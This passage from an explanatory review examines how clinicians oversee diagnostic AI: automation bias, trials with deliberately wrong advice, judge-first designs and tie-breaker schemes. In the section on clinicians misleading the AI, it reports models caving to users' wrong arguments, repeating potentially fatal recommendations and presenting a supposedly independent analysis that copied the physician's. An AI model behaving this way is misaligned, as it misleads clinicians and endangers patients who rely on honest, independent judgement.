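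By calculation from the published counts, CORA alone was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). The physicians were wrong in 215 before they saw its answers and in 128 afterwards. CORA helped them a great deal, but they would have made fewer errors by copying it every time.

In the formula, *c* was about 34%, because the final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. *o* was about 10%, because the final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67 "overturned" decisions, the physician had started with a wrong answer and wasn't persuaded by CORA's right one.

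All 31 catches came from physicians who had already answered correctly before they saw CORA's output. In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start, and none of these ended with a right answer. The reviewers could reject an error if they knew better, but seeing a wrong answer never led them to a right one that they hadn't thought of. (Every physician answered first, so the experiment can't show whether that order made a difference.)

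How many of an AI's mistakes a clinician can catch depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that each hospital measure this overlap, rather than guess at it, by testing its doctors and the model on the same cases. Doctors make more errors when they are exhausted, which doesn't happen to software, while language models invent facts or change their answers when someone reorders the same information. But a model trained on text written by doctors may also have picked up the habits that lead doctors to make mistakes.

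### What 106 earlier experiments found

The pattern in the dermatology experiment is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on chatbots. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

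To compare such different tasks, the analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). Combinations of people and AI scored higher than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but lower than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

If the law or a hospital's ethics rules out letting the software act alone, the relevant comparison is with an unaided doctor, and the average result favours adding AI. If the software could act alone, the average result suggests using either the doctor or the software alone, whichever performs better, at least on the outcomes the researchers measured.

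The average combines opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these. For the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. For the birds, people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference came from which of its answers people kept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the dermatologists, who caught CORA's errors only where they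 already had the right answer.

The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the tasks weren't medical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a more direct test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers chose a suggested score for how suspicious each image looked, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

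Inexperienced readers scored 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the errors. These exact rates may not hold in a clinic, because the study measured trust in a fake AI system, which was wrong in almost a third of the later cases, rather than the use of a real one.

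In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed written cases with the help of a systematically biased model, meaning one whose errors lean in a consistent direction. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. A likely reason is that a visual explanation usually highlights the part of an image that influenced the model most. The doctor still has to work out whether that part supports the diagnosis, just as she did before she saw the explanation.

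### Doctors with a language model

The first randomized trials of chatbots didn't support the idea, familiar in medical informatics, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this idea the field's "fundamental theorem".

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six difficult cases, adapted from real patients whose details had never been public, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Graders who didn't know which physicians had access to GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

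Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without access was 16 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (2 to 30 points).

This study only partly tested review, because the physicians had no finished proposal to check and had to write their own questions to the chatbot. Five of the 25 who received it had never used a chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work, so Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the model should diagnose patients without oversight.

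A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, studied decisions about treatment and testing, with 92 practising physicians and five cases. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, and they didn't do better than GPT-4 alone.

The benefit was much larger in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All the physicians received training in AI, including the limitations of language models, before researchers randomly gave half of them access to a model. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with the model scored an average of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it.

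Both groups had the training, so the trial measures what access to the model added for trained physicians. The group without the model scored low, which left much more room for improvement than in the American trial. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

All of these trials used models that have since been surpassed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, provides a much larger and more recent body of evidence. As of October 26, 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

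The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is informative. However, AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the data for the new analysis. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

A trial that compares doctors with and without a chatbot mixes cases where the chatbot is right with cases where it is wrong. To measure how well doctors catch mistakes, researchers have to know where the mistakes are, and the simplest way is to insert errors into the chatbot's output deliberately.

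Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial of this kind in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left these recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

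The physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, it was about 18 points.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where the advice was fine. If the loss came entirely from the other three, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only around 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

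The comparison group had good advice, so the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison with no AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions. Incorrect support made them less accurate than they had been without AI, so at least some of them would have reached the right answer on their own.

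A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a score and traffic-light colour for how reliable its advice was for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

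The researchers set the warning colour by averaging ratings from three other language models. So the physicians became better reviewers partly because other models had already reviewed the advice. That may well be a good design, but it makes the doctor a less independent check, and it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

In both trials, physicians who received the altered version got wrong advice half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Such frequent errors may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work, so they might catch even fewer errors in practice. But the trials used written cases, and a real patient may say something that exposes a mistake.

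### Why reviewers miss errors and add their own

Psychologists have two related explanations for missed errors, automation bias and complacency. Complacency is a tendency to rely on the machine and monitor it poorly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* traces both explanations to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military. Automation bias and complacency both come from how people divide limited attention, so a doctor with ten things to look at will spend less time on the one that is usually fine.

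That is reasonable behaviour for an individual doctor on a given day, but it makes rare errors especially hard to catch. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, says that people monitor automation less well when it is highly reliable. In the arithmetic above, the better AI was already harder to improve on with *c* fixed at 40%. If clinicians also become less vigilant as the AI gets better, *c* will be lower than 40%.

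Wrong answers also give few signs that they are wrong. A broken thermometer might show an impossible temperature, but a language model's mistaken diagnosis comes in the same confident prose as a correct one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the concern plausible but finds no study that tested it directly. *Cognitive reshaping* offers better support for a related point, that people defer to the software more when its answer is harder to verify.

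The citations in the dermatology experiment show how a cue can mislead. Physicians judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When they had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The same cue helped when CORA was right and the physician was wrong. Physicians then switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they didn't. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

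This may explain why research on explanations is inconsistent. An explanation that mainly makes people agree with the AI more will raise their average score when the AI is usually right, but it will also make the AI's errors more dangerous. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians who received a lot of accurate information about the model's reasoning did better than the model alone. Those who received a little accurate information, or a lot that was only somewhat accurate, did worse than the model.

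Time pressure reduces checking further. AHRQ links automation bias to heavy workloads. It also points out that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, and that one way to save effort is to review the output less carefully. In the trials of wrong advice, physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no patients waiting, so the trials don't show what happens when a doctor is rushed.

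People who distrust the tool make the opposite mistake of rejecting right answers, which raises *o*. Since a good AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones, a little unjustified distrust can do more damage than a lot of unjustified trust. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues scored far below the model they were using, so they must have missed, ignored or never asked for much of what it could have told them. Reviewers need to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A warning to "be more sceptical" won't necessarily help, because it may lead them to reject more of both.

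### Where review improved the result

Whether review has "worked" depends heavily on whether the clinicians who review AI output are compared with unaided clinicians or with the software alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and adding a visual explanation produced no statistically significant further improvement. The dermatologists and the physicians in Pakistan also did better than similar doctors working alone. These gains benefit patients whose doctors would otherwise have had no help, even if the software alone might have done as well or better.

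Human review has improved on the AI's own results mainly where the person was already better at the task, as with the birds. Such tasks are becoming harder to find among written cases. TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* reports that OpenAI's o1 models, now several generations old, outperformed physicians on all six reasoning tasks in a 2026 study. Thomas Buckley, one of the lead researchers, cautions that doctors also examine patients and look at images, and that some of this remains hard or impossible for AI. A doctor can catch an error from an examination or image even when the AI reasons better from the written record.

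Another option is to give the clinician and the AI different parts of the task. Only three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. The combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results this could have been chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was again associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, and they want controlled experiments to test it.

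## Does it help if the clinician judges first?

Judging first can make people rely less on the AI's answer. But in three experiments that compared it with seeing the AI's answer first, judging first didn't make clinicians' final decisions more accurate.

These experiments test only part of what a human in front of the loop does. The participants recorded a first judgement, but the researchers had already chosen the question and decided what counted as a good answer, and nobody asked patients what the decision was meant to achieve.

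### Dog X-rays and cognitive forcing

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and showed a red flag if its confidence was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the image. The other eight first recorded their own answers, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change their answers.

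The AI-first group's final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the human-first group. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, which made agreement easy.

The red flags show anchoring more clearly. A finding with a confidence of 59% should look much like one with 60%, but only the second has a flag. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. In the human-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. So the flag had roughly twice as much influence on radiologists who saw it from the start. The extra influence was mostly on non-urgent findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings and paid less attention to the flags on them.

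Less anchoring didn't lead to better diagnoses. Accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group, while the AI alone reached 94%. On findings that radiologists rarely disagree about, the human-first group was right less often than the AI-first group when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%). Judging first therefore made people slightly more likely to reject bad advice, but also slightly less likely to follow good advice, which was much more common. With 19 participants, the experiment couldn't reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

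The human-first group hardly used the AI because they had anchored on their own first answers. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, even though they had disagreed with the AI far more often than that.

Requiring an answer before the advice appears is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept advice. Other forms show the advice only on request or after a delay. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* by asking participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a substitute with less carbohydrate but a similar taste. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, report that when the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less than people who saw its advice first. However, no group avoided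 automation bias completely.

Experiments on criminal risk scores found smaller benefits. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues describe this gain as marginal, and their own earlier experiment, which had a similar design, found no difference between the two orders.

### When wrong advice follows a right answer

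Judging first helps only if clinicians keep to their judgement after seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged three criminal cases. The participants read witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and an invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The system was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group saw the AI's rating first.

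In the third case, 66% of the human-first group chose the right answer before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43% did after seeing it, a minute or so later. In the AI-first group, 34% were right when they confirmed or modified the rating. The human-first group had therefore lost most of its initial advantage, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

Few of them adopted the AI's wrong answer, and more often the advice made them hedge. Of the 74 people in this group, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 with the AI's wrong one and 32 with "medium" (calculated from the published counts). The experiment counts "medium" as a mistake, but in a hospital such doubt might lead a doctor to order another test, which could be a good outcome.

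Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases, in which participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who had already seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who hadn't seen it yet. This confirms that wrong advice influences people, but it doesn't show that judging first protects them, because the people who averaged 18 hadn't yet seen the advice.

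Professionals and students who read X-rays can also abandon correct answers after wrong feedback from an AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after receiving AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Because all participants judged first, the study doesn't show whether this works better than seeing the AI's answer first. It does show that recording an answer doesn't always stop people from changing it.

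### A trial with 70 physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or a language model judges a case first. They recruited 70 US physicians in late 2024 and early 2025, nearly all of them internal medicine specialists. The physicians had the same written cases and time limit as those in Goh and colleagues' trial of ordinary GPT-4.

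The new trial used a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a colleague. It analysed the case and compared its analysis with the physician's in a table of agreements, disagreements and criticisms, and the physician could then discuss the case with it. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the human-first arm, 43 physicians answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

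| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Human-first arm, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first arm, final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% (median) |

The AI averaged 87%, lower than its median, and neither arm differed significantly from that average. Both arms scored significantly higher than the 75% for physicians with their usual resources, but the study had no separate group of physicians working without the AI. The 75% comes from the human-first arm's first answers, so some of that arm's improvement could come from looking at a case twice.

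The AI-first arm's 3-point lead could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 2 points behind to 8 points ahead, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. The AI-first arm scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect what happens to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons in what Everett and colleagues call an exploratory study, so it is only modest evidence for the AI-first order, but it does not support having the clinician judge first.

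After clinicians in the human-first arm saw the AI's analysis, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital would want to know how dangerous those 12 changes were, but the scores don't measure that.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Judging first should help most when the AI is unreliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the AI unreliable. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

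All participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues predicted that judging first would help people catch the errors. But on the last ten recordings, the human-first group was right only 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%, compared with 65% for the AI-first group. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that this gap, taken alone, could be chance, and the two groups didn't differ over the whole experiment. The safest conclusion is that judging first didn't protect people from the failing AI, and there is only weak evidence that it made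 them worse.

The human-first group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. That confidence was clearly lower by the third set of ten recordings, whereas participants' trust in the AI was clearly lower only by the last set. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

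Their deference made some sense, given what they had heard about the AI. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 recordings, they will disagree on 224. The AI will be right in 192 of those and the physician in 32, so she should switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagree. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the physician will be right in 80% of their disagreements and should keep her own answer. Judging first shows her that she and the AI disagree, but a single disagreement looks the same in both situations, so she also needs to know how reliable the AI is now.

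The experiment exaggerates some features of real failures. Few medical products go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have the patient in front of her as well as a recording. But a slower or subtler failure in a busy clinic might be even harder to notice. The AI's reliability also always fell in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so the researchers can't separate the effects of the AI's errors, the pictures and fatigue.

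### When the clinician misleads the AI

In the human-first arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI received the physician's answers before producing its own. It was told to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it didn't reliably do so. The researchers compared 29 of these cases with 29 in which the AI had received only the case details. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but only 3% of those where it hadn't.

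The trial therefore changed two things at once, because the physician could anchor on the AI's answer in one arm and the AI's answer could shift toward the physician's in the other. A doctor who gets her own diagnosis back as a "second opinion" may become more confident without having learned anything. The AI also had less to add when the physician judged first, which could have hidden a benefit of that order.

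Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how clinicians' notes affect AI recommendations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model received the case alone, with notes from an expert whose list of possible diagnoses included the right one, or with notes from a clinician whose list omitted it.

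The models included the right diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average when they were given the expert's notes. Part of that gain is copying, because the notes already contained the right diagnosis. The misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

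The misleading notes also recommended next steps that could harm the patient, and expert clinicians had rated how serious the harm might be. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, in its high-reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

A model that never gives in is also a problem, because clinicians can't correct it when it is wrong. When Lopez and colleagues argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so about 6% or 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the researchers argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer in only 26% to 28% of runs. The researchers wrote the simulated clinicians' notes and arguments, and newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than the large differences between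 models.

In a further test, three models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes when the notes began with a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in her reasoning, at least as measured by whether the right diagnosis appeared on the list. The models kept the benefit of the expert notes, but the statement didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

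For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the AI for its diagnoses before entering the clinician's. The clinician can still judge before seeing the AI's answer. She can write down her view while the software analyses the record separately, with each answer hidden until both are complete. Even then, the two may not be fully independent, because a patient's record often includes a diagnosis that some doctor already suspects.

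### Two independent judgements and a tie-breaker

When a doctor and an AI judge a case separately and disagree, someone has to decide what to do. In the experiments above, the same doctor looked at both answers and chose. Another option is to ask a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this method a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. With two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among all three. The AI never decides alone, because at least one person has independently chosen each final answer.

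For example, suppose that the first person is right 85% of the time, the AI 90% and the tie-breaker 85%, and that their errors are independent. For 1,000 cases, the results are as follows:

| First person and AI | Cases | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 765 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 85 | 72 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 135 | 115 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 952 |

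The final answer is right in 95.2% of cases, more often than any of the three alone. The tie-breaker judges only the 220 cases out of 1,000 that produce a disagreement.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, but a faint shadow on a scan, for example, can mislead the AI and both doctors. Suppose the overall accuracies stay the same, but each doctor is right in only half of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. Both doctors must be right to correct the AI, which now happens in 25 of those cases instead of 72. The doctors are slightly more accurate on the other 900 cases, which offsets a little of the loss. The total falls to 91.4%, barely above the AI's 90%. If each doctor is right in only a quarter of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the procedure is exactly as accurate as the AI alone, and if the doctors share even more of the AI's errors, it is less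 accurate.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy. The others included fake videos, online reviews and predictions of whether an offender would be arrested again. For each case, they paired the judgements of people who hadn't seen the AI's advice and worked out what decision the method would have produced. They then compared these decisions with those of people who had seen the advice.

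The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation, and worse in three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

The method did well mainly because people are reluctant to change their answers. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker chose the same answer as the AI 71% of the time. If the doctor in the example, who is right 85% of the time alone, judged first and then responded to the AI's advice at the average rates in these data, she would be right about 88% of the time, which is better than she would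 do alone but worse than the AI.

But the method was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The tie-breakers hadn't seen the AI's answer, but they often made the same mistake independently, which is the overlap that the example warns about. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A hospital that mainly wants protection against rare AI failures shouldn't assume that a method with better average accuracy will provide it.

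The second person also costs money, and in these data disagreements occurred in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A department could keep its most experienced specialist for this role, and Berger and colleagues found larger gains when the tie-breaker was a strong performer. However, nobody in this analysis worked in a live team, and every question had two possible answers. A list of possible diagnoses would need a rule for what counts as agreement, and the method can't determine what a patient wants.

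### The effort of judging first and the record it leaves

Judging first seems to take slightly more time, if any. The radiologists in the study of dog X-rays averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order, although individual times varied widely. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 688 seconds per case in the human-first arm and 631 in the AI-first arm, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, all in the human-first arm, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was less likely to be due to chance. That would add about half an hour to a clinic with 20 such cases.

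Judging first takes time, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a decision that already feels finished also takes mental effort. In their study, the group that judged first found the AI less useful and was less likely to want a colleague's opinion after disagreeing with it. That reluctance to consult is a disadvantage, because a disagreement is a good reason to ask a colleague.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular independent judgements might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. That is plausible, but single-session experiments can't test it. None of these experiments followed patients to see whether the order of judgement affected their health.

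Having the doctor judge first does reliably produce a record of what she thought before the AI could influence her. In the earlier calculation, a doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 22% of recordings. If the AI starts to get every recording wrong, she will disagree on 80%. She may blame herself, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done, but a hospital that compares many doctors' first answers could see that they all began to disagree with the AI more often at the same time.

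A record of overrides would also have exposed the failure in that experiment, since both groups were still rejecting more than half of the AI's answers at the end. With a subtler fault, doctors who see the AI's answer first might accept many of its errors and leave few overrides. If they recorded their own answers first, the record would show the disagreement even if they later changed their minds, provided someone at the hospital regularly checked it.

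## How are systems built so that the person leads?

The simplest way to have a clinician judge first is to hide the AI's answer until she has recorded her own. But she then gets no help while working out the case, which may be when she needs it most. Some designs are meant to help her at that stage without giving her an answer. Others let the AI produce an answer but limit how it can be used before a person steps in.

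### Help during the process: pilots choosing an airport

When a plane can't land at its planned destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, sometimes within minutes. *Beyond Recommendations* compared ways of supporting this choice, using 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. A tablet beside the controls showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with the weather, the runways and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

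- **Baseline:** the table appeared only after an emergency, with no AI.
- **Recommendations:** after an emergency, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- **Continuous support:** the table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red. The system never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** pilots had the highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

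With continuous support, a diversion goes like this.

1. During normal flight, the system highlights anything that might make a nearby airport unsuitable, such as a wet runway.
2. The pilot uses the highlights to keep a rough plan in mind for an urgent landing.
3. When something goes wrong, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the highlights change to suit it. A crosswind that is usually harmless may matter after an engine failure.
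4. The pilot compares the airports and picks one.

The most revealing scenario was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg. A power cut closed Hamburg's airport, and the versions with recommendations ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative, so many other planes would be heading there, but the system took no account of traffic. Although the pilots knew that the AI considered only what was in the table, six of the eight who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of the eight in the baseline group. So did four with only continuous support and three with both.

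Pilots without any AI made this mistake least often. Because the groups were so small, only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant, so the ranking of the three AI versions is uncertain.

Continuous support could also bias pilots. It marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good airport to choose. Pilots thought the wet runways were unimportant but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the colour was why Hanover had seemed worth considering.

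The help did save time in some situations. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than the baseline group. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of them had already planned where to go, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their choice. Pilots without a plan of their own had to check the recommendation from scratch.

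Continuous support takes up pilots' attention during uneventful flight, and the resulting plan can go out of date. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and because the plane had moved in that time, they had to reorient themselves. A plan for an urgent landing was also little use when Hamburg airport closed, because the pilots had plenty of time and needed somewhere convenient for the passengers. The study tested one pilot at a time, whereas airliners normally have two who can check each other.

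Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them, such as the minimum fuel on arrival, so they could set limits as well as judge options. But some pilots relaxed the criteria until the system recommended the airport they already favoured, then took the result as confirmation. This was weak evidence, because they had changed the criteria to get the answer they wanted. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his preferred airport this way, which made him reconsider. Several pilots suggested setting the criteria before any recommendation appears, which would put the pilot in front of the loop and make it harder to adjust the criteria to suit a favoured airport.

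Research on this sort of control is scarce in medicine. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) reviews ways for clinicians to adjust a system already in use, by changing its inputs, its outputs or some of its internal settings. The search found 3,466 records, but only 15 studies met the criteria.

Some medical designs do support the process, though. *Beyond Recommendations* describes one by Lindvall and colleagues that directs pathologists to parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how the model classified them. The developers set it to flag generously, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly sure the rest is clear. A proposed redesign of a sepsis tool gives a risk score and also suggests which lab tests would most reduce the uncertainty about a patient.

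*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) makes the general case for such tools. It argues that "decision support" is often a misnomer, because the software presents a finished conclusion that competes with the doctor's own. In its example, one patient is recovering and another is getting worse, but the two have identical readings at one moment. A model given only those readings makes the same prediction for both. A tool that showed how each patient had changed would help with the doctor's actual task of managing an illness over time. The article does not test such a tool.

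### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

In diagnosis, the hard part is often choosing between several explanations for the same symptoms, whereas in flight it was gathering information. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a design to support this choice, which he calls evaluative AI.

1. The system may remove very unlikely diagnoses or suggest some to consider.
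2. The clinician picks a diagnosis that she wants to examine.
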